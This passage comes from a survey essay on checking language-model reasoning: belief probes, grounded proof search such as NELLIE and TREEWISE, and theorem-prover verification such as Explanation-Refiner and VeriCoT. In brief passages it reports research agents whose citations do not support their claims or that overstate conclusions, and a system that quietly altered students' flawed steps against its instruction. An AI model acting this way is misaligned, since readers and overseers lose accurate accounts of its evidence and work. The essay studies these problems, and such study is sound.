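| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that answers five versions of each question has five chances to make a mistake. If GPT-5.4-mini had been right 98.9% of the time on every version, independently, it would have got all five right for about 95% of the questions, but its actual score is far lower. The drop came from logical changes, such as replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Putting a question into the passive voice made almost no difference.

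I think some of these failures aren't evidence about belief. One question in the set puts three negatives in front of the claim that cats are mammals. Someone who gets this wrong has probably lost count of the negatives and still believes the claim.

Reasoning at length raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved on stacked negations but got much worse on questions about "all" and "some", where all 119 of its "cannot be determined" answers were wrong.

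Simpler negations also cause problems. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not", although the meaning was the same. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models that had answered a prompt correctly changed their answer in only 28.9–62.6% of cases when the prompt was negated. Plain paraphrases seem to cause far fewer problems. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, though ten pairs is a very small sample.

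*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) came closer to the philosophers' definition by testing whether models' decisions match their stated judgements. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model for three judgements of how likely something was and 13 decisions that depended on it, including bets. They then checked whether a single number, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 responses.

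It predicted them well for the most capable models. A single question asking for a probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less coherent and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. This is the best evidence I know of that asking a strong model what it believes is a reasonable test. However, the researchers asked for probabilities about uncertain events, while Entailer asks yes-or-no questions about science facts.

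They also found that beliefs shift during reasoning. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave depended on which piece of reasoning came first. Entailer avoids this influence by asking about each premise on its own. But this measures what the model believes before reasoning, which may differ from what it would conclude afterwards.

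### Comparing answers with internal activity

Researchers can also use a probe to look for beliefs inside a model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Early probes were unreliable. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one method's accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

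Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the small model that always said yes. The probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model therefore contained information about validity that was missing from its replies. Most of this information was also present in the probabilities the model gave to "YES" and "NO", which ranked the valid conclusion higher 88.7% of the time. "YES" always had the higher probability, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger margin to count an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over these probabilities shrank to 0.8 percentage points.

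This is fairly encouraging for Entailer's approach, which uses the probabilities as well as the word. It also means the 0.5 cutoff for belief is somewhat arbitrary, since a model can rank statements well and still accept too many of them.

The probe wasn't a pure measure of validity either. It still scored 0.817 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so it must have been partly detecting whether the conclusion sounded plausible. Entailer's step scorer may have the same fault.

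On ordinary questions, asking a model whether its answer is true and probing its internal state give similar results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on science, common-sense and fact-checking questions. Asking scored 0.93–0.95, and an internal measure scored 0.91–0.97 on the same scale. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, asking scored 0.48 and the internal measure 0.93. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked only at the statements about which each model was most confident. On one set of true and false statements, a probe predicted the truth better than the model's own confidence did in all 15 models tested.

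These methods learn from examples labelled by whether they are correct, so they detect signs of truth rather than belief. Their results therefore don't establish that models know the misconceptions are false. A model could believe a misconception, in whatever sense models have beliefs, while its internal activity also reflected that people are often wrong about the topic.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives another reason not to treat a probe's score as conclusive. Tran compared a probe with three other measures of confidence while a user questioned a model's answers. In one model, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The score seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer, though this didn't hold up in four of the other models. In the same conversations, the model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking,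 while the probability it gave to the wording of its answer often rose.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who held views now known to be false, and tested whether the model came to believe those views. After training on 300 in-character answers, the model played the part convincingly. But a truth probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the probe's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs only 14% of the time. A more intensive kind of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may be tracking how likely a statement is to appear in text. The challenge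 test doesn't depend on a probe, however, and a proof system could challenge each premise in the same way before accepting it.

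## Tying the premises to source documents

A model's answers can be false yet consistent with each other, so asking it more questions won't reliably expose the mistake. Some systems therefore accept a leaf premise only if a source text supports it, which makes the proof grounded. A reader who doubts a premise can look it up, and whoever runs the system can decide which sources to trust.

This restriction makes proofs much harder to find. There are many reasonable arguments that a magnet will stick to a belt buckle, but most use at least one sentence that a given collection of facts doesn't contain. According to *NELLIE*, Entailer considers at most a couple of dozen sets of premises, while a search for a fully grounded proof has to consider hundreds or thousands.

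### NELLIE's three rules

NELLIE is a modern version of an expert system, an older kind of program that answered questions by applying hand-written rules to a store of facts. It still uses a search program written in the logic language Prolog, but a language model with 3 billion parameters writes the rules as needed during the search. The facts are about 9,000 English sentences from WorldTree, the collection that EntailmentBank's annotators also used.

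NELLIE has three ways to prove a statement *h*:

1. Find a stored fact that entails *h*.
2. Generate two premises that together entail *h*, then prove both of them.
3. Retrieve a stored fact, generate a second premise so that the two together entail *h*, then prove only the second.

It always tries the first rule before the other two. It also treats the question's background (everything except the last sentence) as a fact, since some steps depend on the situation described there.

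The second and third rules produce about 100 different pairs of premises each time. Many would be useless because nothing in WorldTree matches them, so NELLIE steers the model towards WorldTree's phrasing. Some of its prompts include a template such as "___ is a kind of ___", which NELLIE chooses based on the facts that supported the answers to similar training questions. The third rule also takes one of its two premises directly from WorldTree.

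Classifiers then filter the results. One group checks whether a single fact entails a statement, and another checks whether two premises together entail their conclusion. NELLIE also uses Entailer's self-querying, and drops a pair if the model's confidence in either premise is below 0.5. Most of the proof therefore has to meet this confidence threshold as well as match a source. This removes false premises early, but it can also exclude a stored fact because the model gives it low confidence, even though the collection is supposed to determine what counts as true.

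NELLIE scores a statement that matches a stored fact by the classifier's confidence that the fact entails it. Any other statement gets the lowest score among its premises and the step that joins them, as in NLProofS. This lets NELLIE abandon a branch as soon as one part scores below the best proof found so far.

NELLIE searches for up to three minutes per answer option and picks the option with the highest-scoring proof. If it finds no proof for any option, it gives no answer.

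### One proof from top to bottom

In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis is that the particles in a block of iron move more rapidly as it melts. No stored fact entails this, so NELLIE generates two premises. It has no direct match for those either and breaks each into two more, and these four do match stored facts. The tree, lightly reworded, is:

- As a block of iron melts, its particles move more rapidly.
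  - A block of iron is a kind of object.
    - A block of something is a kind of object. *(stored fact: a block is a kind of object)*
    - Iron is a kind of thing. *(stored fact: iron is a kind of metal)*
  - If an object melts, its particles move more rapidly.
    - Melting means changing from solid to liquid by gaining heat energy. *(stored fact: almost the same sentence)*
    - If an object gains heat energy, its particles move more rapidly. *(stored fact: as a substance's temperature rises, its molecules move faster)*

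Suppose the four matches score 0.98, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.72, and the three steps score 0.95 each (these numbers are invented). The proof then scores 0.72, from the last match.

The last match deserves a low score. Gaining heat usually raises an object's temperature, but while the object is melting, its temperature stays the same until the solid is gone. The stored fact is true, but it doesn't support the leaf in the case the proof is about. *NELLIE* presents this tree as an example of a high-quality proof, and most readers would probably accept it. The grounding of a leaf is only as reliable as the judgement that the source entails it, and in NELLIE a neural network makes that judgement.

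### How well NELLIE did

NELLIE answered 71.4% of questions correctly on both of its main tests, drawn from EntailmentBank and WorldTree. Entailer with a model of the same size, searching up to three levels deep, scored about 23 points lower on the first and 26 points lower on the second. With one-step proofs, the gaps narrowed to 6.5 and 23.7 points. The 11-billion-parameter Entailer beat NELLIE by less than three points on each test.

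The comparison between the 3-billion-parameter systems suggests that a source can make up for a model's weak judgement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grounding. NELLIE also had extra classifiers and considered many more candidates. In addition, both sets of questions were designed so that WorldTree's facts support the right answers, and NELLIE could look up those facts while Entailer had to rely on what its model had learned.

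Removing the templates lowered NELLIE's accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points, and removing the third rule lowered it by 3 to 4. Replacing the model that turns questions into hypotheses with a general-purpose one lowered it by more than 10. This was partly because the replacement tended to write true statements even for wrong options, so a flawless proof could still lead to the wrong answer.

NELLIE also improved without retraining when it was given the common knowledge that OpenBookQA's questions require, gaining 11 to 12 points of accuracy on them. This is closer to a best case than TeachMe's result, because the facts were written for these very questions, while TeachMe had to find corrections from earlier questions that happened to apply.

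On EntailmentBank, it failed most often because it found no proof of the right answer. When it answered correctly, the proof was usually good. The researchers inspected 50 of these proofs and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 had a gap in one step.

### TREEWISE: from a list of facts to Wikipedia

Few subjects have a collection as tidy as WorldTree. Weir and colleagues rebuilt NELLIE as TREEWISE, which can search ordinary Wikipedia articles. For each statement it wants to prove, TREEWISE does the following:

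1. It retrieves passages that may be relevant and checks whether any of them entails the statement. If one does, the statement becomes a leaf.
2. It checks whether the statement paraphrases one it has already considered. If so, it reuses the earlier work.
3. It asks a language model to draw inferences from the passages that might help.
4. It asks the model for sets of premises that would together prove the statement, encouraging it to use those inferences.
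5. It removes sets that repeat each other.
6. It filters out sets that don't entail the statement, using a step classifier trained to a stricter standard than Entailer's.
7. It repeats the process on the remaining premises.

The search ends when TREEWISE has expanded 80 statements, or sooner if it has a proof and no remaining branch could beat it.

The third instruction is the main change for Wikipedia. NELLIE can use a retrieved fact as a premise because WorldTree's facts are single sentences such as "iron is a kind of metal". A 100-word Wikipedia passage may contain the needed fact among unrelated details and partial sentences. For a question about which object will refract a laser beam, a passage on the history of optics might support the inference that glass prisms refract light, which is short enough to use as a premise. Drawing such inferences from passages makes TREEWISE partly forward-chaining,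 although it still searches mainly by backward chaining.

When one of these inferences appears in a proof, TREEWISE checks it with the first instruction, like any other premise. The prompt for that check asks the model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether one could reasonably infer the statement "using only the information" in the passage.

TREEWISE also allows steps with more than two premises and gives the model several passages' worth of inferences at once, whereas NELLIE supplied at most one fact. NELLIE often wasted time trying to prove the same unprovable claim in different words, which the paraphrase check addresses. Prompts to a general model replaced most of the parts that Weir and colleagues had trained on science questions, so the system is easier to use on a new subject.

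Retrieval over Wikipedia has to be broad. TREEWISE finds 1,000 passages by keyword, and a second model picks the best 30. Even so, it answered EntailmentBank questions less accurately from Wikipedia than from WorldTree. An encyclopedia is a poor source of statements that everyone knows, such as that a block is an object.

### Writing down what the model knows

One remedy is to have a model write the missing general statements in advance. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call such a set a microtheory in *From Models to Microtheories* (2024). The name comes from older work in formal logic, where it meant a small, self-contained set of assumptions about one topic.

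They gave GPT-4 854 school-science questions and asked it for facts that would support the right answers. They kept only general statements, dropping ones like "the man is running", which left 20,561. Removing paraphrases and statements entailed by others reduced these to 8,722. They then ran TREEWISE on the training questions to see which facts its proofs used, and selected up to 1,000 that covered as many of the proofs as possible. Choosing the most frequently used facts instead would waste space, because two versions of Newton's second law would both score highly when one is enough.

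Adding all 20,561 statements to Wikipedia raised the share of correct answers that TREEWISE could ground from 84% to 92%. Accuracy on 249 new questions rose from 69.2% to 78%. Adding only 1,000 selected statements gave 73% accuracy, and adding 100 or 500 generally didn't improve it. The 1,000 statements grounded about as many answers as WorldTree, a hand-written collection that was expensive to produce and is more than ten times as long.

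The approach worked less well on questions from medical licensing exams. Larger microtheories supplied more of the leaves, but didn't clearly increase the number of answers that TREEWISE could ground. Medicine has fewer general principles that apply to many questions and more isolated facts, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. Weir and colleagues estimate that a microtheory would need about 940 training questions to contain a key fact for 90% of science questions, and about 9,000 for 90% of medical questions.

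GPT-4 wrote the statements, so a proof based on them is grounded in a text but not in an independent source. When TREEWISE had the full set, they supplied about three-quarters of the knowledge in its science proofs. The rise from 84% to 92% shows that more proofs ended in a written statement, but it is little evidence that those statements are true. If GPT-4's microtheory included the false claim that copper is magnetic, every proof that used that claim would still count as grounded.

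This approach still has a practical advantage over Entailer, which generates new premises for every question. A subject expert could read 1,000 sentences in a day or two and correct the false ones, creating a source they could trust for later questions. The gains above came without that review.

### What a source can't guarantee

Independent sources also contain mistakes. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used a language model to search the rest of it for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the 700. The true rate is probably higher, since the search will have missed some contradictions and can't find mistakes that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

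In one case, a French nobleman received a title in 1515 according to one Wikipedia article, but a table in another dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. TREEWISE accepts a statement once a single passage supports it, so it could accept either date. As a rough calculation, if each leaf had an independent 3.3% chance of contradicting something else in Wikipedia, about one in eight four-leaf proofs would contain such a leaf.

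A citation also doesn't ensure that the source supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations, then checked each cited sentence against its source. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. More searching lowered this share. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

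These figures may understate how many claims the sources support. Another language model judged the claims, and the researchers reviewed only 50–100 of its judgements. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant to cover only some of them. Still, the pages were relevant much more often than they supported the claims, which is why a system like TREEWISE needs to check whether a page entails a claim as well as whether it is on the right topic.

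Even a sentence that supports a claim can mislead when taken out of context. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. For each conclusion, one model searched the documents for support, and another looked for limits and counterevidence. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

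In one example, a report concluded that a certain way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion. One of its sources found that people preferred images made the new way, but a table in the same paper showed a lower score on another test. The claim would have passed a check of the preference result alone. At least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or higher for each of seven systems on each of four sets of questions. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

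These were long reports that combined many sources. A leaf such as "iron is a kind of metal" is much harder to exaggerate, but the same problem could affect TREEWISE, which judges each passage on its own and doesn't look for counterevidence elsewhere. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that checked the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. Singha Roy and colleagues' method, published two months later, covers more of the chain but assumes the sources are reliable.

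### Bad steps from good sources

The reasoning above the leaves can fail even when every leaf is true and supported by its source. *NELLIE* gives several proofs of false answers from true facts. In one, planting a tree harms an ecosystem because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Entailer's strawberry proof makes the same mistake. In another, NELLIE had to prove that cutting wood with a saw requires light. It generated the premise "saw requires light" and matched it to the stored fact that seeing requires light, apparently reading "saw" as the past tense of "see".

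Recent work on multi-step questions often doesn't look for such errors. *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, organises sub-questions into a tree and retrieves text for each, but scores only the final answers. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks the steps while the model is still writing them. Each step has to state one relation between two things, such as who directed a film, and a separate verifier compares it with the supplied passages. The verifier distinguishes a step that isn't in the passages from one that gets the relation wrong, and gives the model feedback on how to fix it.

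On three sets of questions about Wikipedia, five small models averaged 76.7% accuracy without checks and 85.6% with the verifier. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%. This is a reason for caution about systems like Entailer, which use the same model to write and judge premises. But Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier for this task and didn't train the models that checked themselves, so some of the difference may come from training rather than from using a separate model. With GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, the verifier raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on a sample of 300 questions.

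Their automated search also found no complete chain of support in the supplied passages for between 3% and 14% of the validation questions in each set, and they left these questions out of the test. When a question lacks full support, a system that gives the expected answer gets full marks for accuracy even though it can't have grounded every step, and a system that requires grounding may lose marks for declining to answer.

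## Checking the steps with formal logic

NELLIE used true facts to build a proof that planting a tree harms an ecosystem. Its classifiers should have rejected the faulty step, but they are neural networks and make mistakes. A theorem prover instead applies fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on how plausible the conclusion sounds. But provers accept only formal logic, so a person or a language model must first translate the English.

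### One step in first-order logic

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, give an example from QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions where each explanation combines two facts. The hypothesis is that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids, a kind of fat. The two facts are that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus. Most readers would accept this explanation.

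In first-order logic, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Slightly simplified, the first fact becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z (Virus(x) ∧ Envelope(y) ∧ Phospholipids(z) ∧ Has(x, y) ∧ MadeOf(y, z))

and the hypothesis becomes

∃x ∃y ∃z (Virus(x) ∧ Coating(y) ∧ Phospholipids(z) ∧ Has(x, y) ∧ MadeOf(y, z))

The only difference is that one has "Envelope" where the other has "Coating". The prover treats these as arbitrary labels, so it must allow for a world where viruses have phospholipid envelopes but nothing counts as a coating. In that world the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the step fails. The second fact doesn't help, because it is about proteins and its translation uses a third label, "Coat", which has no connection to "Coating". *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated.

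After the failure, a language model added two sentences to the explanation. One was that an envelope can be considered a type of coating:

∀y (Envelope(y) → Coating(y))

The prover then found a proof that used only this rule and the first fact, so the fact about proteins, half of the original explanation, was unnecessary.

The full formulas also treat most verbs as events. "The father and son kicked the ball" becomes a kicking event with the father and the son as agents and the ball as the thing acted on. This helps preserve who did what to whom.

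### What a pass certifies

Passing the check shows that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, not that the premises are true. For example, a proof that a magnet will stick to a wooden table would pass if it relied on the premise that magnets stick to wood.

A pass also doesn't certify the translation. In another of Quan and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. One premise is that natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment, which the language model translated (again simplified) as

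∀x ∀y ∀z (NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z) → Leaves(y, z))

This means that if a natural disaster happens anywhere, every animal leaves every environment. The prover correctly derived from this rule that the deer leaves the woodland, and the system recorded the explanation as valid. But the English premise is only that disasters *can* make animals leave, so the written argument still doesn't prove that the deer leaves.

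A rejection is less conclusive than a pass, even as a judgment about the formulas alone. No program can always determine that a first-order conclusion does *not* follow, so a prover may run out of time. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same formulas sometimes gave different results, and its method takes a majority vote.

### Most human-written explanations failed

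Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, examined explanations that people had written or assembled for three datasets. Two were QASC and WorldTree's science questions. The third was e-SNLI, in which crowdworkers explained why one sentence follows from another. Researchers in language processing and semantics translated each explanation and its conclusion into first-order logic. They then judged for themselves, without a prover, whether the conclusion followed. The table gives their verdicts in percent:

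| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| Valid, some premises unnecessary | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 | 21.9 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 26.0 |
| Logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 | 20.5 |

Only 42.3% of the explanations were valid on average. QASC did worst, probably in part because its explanations are limited to two facts. One of its logical errors was concluding that chordates are vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system. An example with no discernible argument was that plants need animals to reproduce because plants need seed dispersal and animals "probably" disperse seeds.

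These percentages are rough. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but the published figures are all fractions of 49 or 51, so each column seems to be based on about 50. Two annotators judging the same examples agreed 72% of the time.

The verdicts also depend on how charitably one reads the English. One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is *not* affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type, because seed type is inherited, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Read literally, this argument fails, because the environment might affect inherited characteristics too. Valentino and colleagues allowed the last premise to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics. The argument still needed another premise, that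 anything affected by a change in its environment is affected by its environment, because the question is about *changes* in the environment. They classified the argument as missing a plausible premise, but a stricter reader could have called the missing "only" a logical error.

The largest group of invalid explanations was therefore incomplete rather than wrong, and Ansari and Liza later found the same with derivations for logic problems. A model that learns by imitating human-written proofs will learn to leave the same things out.

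### Explanation-Refiner: returning the failure to the model

If a missing premise is the most common fault, a language model may be able to supply it. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system called Explanation-Refiner to do this. It works as follows:

1. A language model translates the explanation into axioms, which the prover takes as given, and the hypothesis into a theorem to prove.
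2. The prover, Isabelle, reports any syntax errors, and the model gets up to three attempts to fix them.
3. The model writes a rough proof in English and then turns it into formal steps.
4. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all pass, the system accepts the explanation.
5. Otherwise, the system gives the model the first step that failed and the error message. The model removes irrelevant sentences and revises the rest, and the process starts again.

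In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that a woman in glasses is perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation, that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book, failed the proof check. The model then split it into two rules, that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. This also failed, because nothing connected perusing an album with being "with" it. The proof passed once the model added that if a woman is perusing a photo album, she is with a book.

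Quan and colleagues tested this on 300 examples from the three datasets in the 2021 audit. With GPT-4, up to ten rounds of revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

The starting figures are much lower than the 63%, 25% and 39% of explanations that the audit found valid, although both studies used the same sampling method. Annotators could read a sentence charitably, while the prover had to use whatever formula the model wrote. Syntax errors also caused many of the early failures. When GPT-4 did the translation for Llama 2, a weaker model, the share of e-SNLI explanations that Llama 2 successfully revised rose from 7% to 65%. A low pass rate can therefore reflect poor translation as much as poor reasoning.

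The revised explanations could also have passed by becoming false or by restating the answer. Human checkers found no factual errors in GPT-4's revised explanations for e-SNLI or WorldTree, and errors in 1.8% of those for QASC. One false sentence (it isn't clear whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 wrote it) was that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is not true of snakes. Explanations that only repeated the premise and hypothesis were fairly rare, but more common on harder questions.

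These results are reassuring only about correct answers, because the test paired every science question with its correct answer. A system that chooses between answers would also have to run the loop on the wrong ones. If a proof that magnets stick to wooden tables failed because a premise was missing, the model could supply a false one, and the prover would accept it.

### More passes, but not necessarily better translations

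The 2025 system that repaired the virus example is a successor to Explanation-Refiner. It analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it, and a language model then checks whether "all" and "some" are used sensibly. The system also tests whether the axioms contradict each other by replacing the theorem with "False" and checking whether the prover can prove it. This test is needed because anything can be proved from contradictory axioms, so a proof from them would be meaningless.

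With DeepSeek-V3, an open model, 95% of explanations passed within ten rounds on e-SNLI, 90% on QASC and 73% on WorldTree. The figures for Explanation-Refiner were 69%, 38% and 31%. Much of the benefit came from feedback showing where the proof had failed. When the feedback to GPT-4o showed only that the proof had failed, its WorldTree score fell from 56% to 17%.

Quan and colleagues measured how faithful the translations were by using a set of rules to turn the formulas back into English, then scoring the result's similarity to the original sentence. Average scores rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on e-SNLI, from 0.57 to 0.78 on QASC and from 0.42 to 0.60 on WorldTree. But similarity scores can stay high even when meaning is lost. In their example, "The boy is inside of the building" scored 0.93 when it came back as "Boy in side building" and still scored 0.81 when the result left out the building.

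They also had people look for errors that the prover can't detect, such as "all" in place of "some". Removing the check on "all" and "some" raised the rate of such errors in DeepSeek-V3's translations by 6 to 10 percentage points. Yet the share of explanations that passed changed by at most three points, and rose on two of the three datasets. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the translations are right.

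*FaithformBench* (2026) sorts translation errors into "error induction", where a valid step becomes a false formula; "silent correction", where an invalid step becomes a true one; and "semantic drift", which covers other changes of meaning. Silent correction is the most worrying in a system meant to catch bad reasoning, and there is some evidence that it is common. In *LeanSide* (2026), which checks students' mathematical proofs, experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, would have stopped the formal version from compiling, so the system corrected it despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

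### VeriCoT: checking a chain of thought

Explanation-Refiner revises an explanation until it passes. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, start with a chain of thought that a model has already written and look for premises that would make each step follow. For each step, their system does the following:

1. It translates the step into logic, reusing labels from earlier steps where possible. If this fails, it marks the step "untranslatable".
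2. A solver checks whether the step contradicts anything accepted so far. If it does, the system marks it "contradiction".
3. If the step already follows, the system accepts it.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. If the step still doesn't follow, the system marks it "ungrounded".

In one example, a document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. The question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies in 2023. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18, which doesn't follow from a birth year alone. The system therefore adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the solver accepts the step.

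Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the step had instead stated that Charlie is at most 15. But the premise as they formalised it sets an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with his being 15 or younger, so the step should be "ungrounded" instead. A contradiction would require another premise setting a lower limit on his age.

They tested the system on chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for ProofWriter's artificial puzzles, biomedical questions from BioASQ and tax-law questions from SARA (all figures in percent):

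| Questions | Answers that were correct | Chains that passed | Correct answers among chains that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8 | 45.2 | 94.1 |
| BioASQ | 81.4 | 25.3 | 84.3 |
| SARA | 80.0 | 15.2 | 87.0 |

A version of Explanation-Refiner adapted to the task passed only 14.8%, 1.5% and 6.8% of chains. On ProofWriter, a pass from VeriCoT is strong evidence that the answer is right, but on BioASQ it raises the chance of a correct answer by only three percentage points.

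Most correct answers outside ProofWriter also came with chains that failed. On SARA, only about one correct answer in six had a chain that passed. Some of the rest may have been right by luck, and some may have had good reasoning that the system couldn't translate or support. The results don't distinguish these cases because Feng and colleagues compared passes with correct answers, not with human judgements of the reasoning.

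When a chain failed, they also gave the model the errors and asked it to revise. The pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but accuracy changed by less than two points on each dataset. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses similar checks in training and also checks whether each step adds something new, which discourages a model from passing by repeating itself.

### The dispute over formal checking

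Weir and colleagues describe formal logic as brittle. They cite evidence that people judge deductions less strictly than formal axioms require and accept somewhat incomplete explanations. In their view, how much support a conclusion needs depends on the subject and the situation. By that standard, the virus explanation was acceptable from the start to any reader who knows that an envelope is a kind of coating.

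The best reply is that the rejection was still useful, because it turned an unstated assumption into a short, general sentence that a reader can check. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which extends Explanation-Refiner, uses failed proof steps in this way to identify missing rules. A prover also addresses Arkoudas and Batzoglou's objection to "entailment by democracy", because it rejects a fallacy no matter how many people find it convincing.

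However, adding the right premise can make any step valid. If the step goes from *P* to *C*, the rule "if *P*, then *C*" is enough. The last sentence in the photo album example is close to such a rule. The prover's verdict is exact, but whether the argument is any good still depends on someone judging whether to believe the new premise. In VeriCoT, another language model makes this judgement as an optional check. On SARA, it found 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

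The belt-buckle proof shows both the benefit and the risk. A prover would reject the step from "a belt buckle is made of metal" and "metal is sometimes magnetic" to "a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic", but it would accept the step after either of two repairs. The easiest repair is to add a rule that anything made of metal is sometimes magnetic, which is false for gold rings. A better repair is to add the unstated fact that some buckles contain magnetic steel.

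Some everyday premises also have no good translation. First-order logic has symbols for "all" and "some" but not for "often". If "seeds are often found inside fruits" becomes a rule about all fruits, the prover will conclude that a strawberry's seeds are inside it. If it becomes a claim about some fruits, the prover will reject the same reasoning about an apple. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* lets users change the logic, which may help with such cases, but someone has to choose the right one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also points out that a sentence may not have a single correct formal counterpart. "Metal is sometimes magnetic" could mean that some metals are magnetic or that a piece of metal is magnetic at some times.

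Supporters of formal methods have also worked on mistranslation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates back and forth between English and logic to find the stage where the meaning changed, then repairs only that stage. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) uses a checklist of common faults, including reversed implications and confusion over who did what to whom. These methods should catch many errors like the one about the deer, but they can't decide between two reasonable readings of a sentence.

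### Why mathematics is easier

Formal checking has gone much further in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean.

Translation into Lean can also go wrong. The post gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but wouldn't accept any proof of it. A statement can also be true but different from the one intended. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's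 main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

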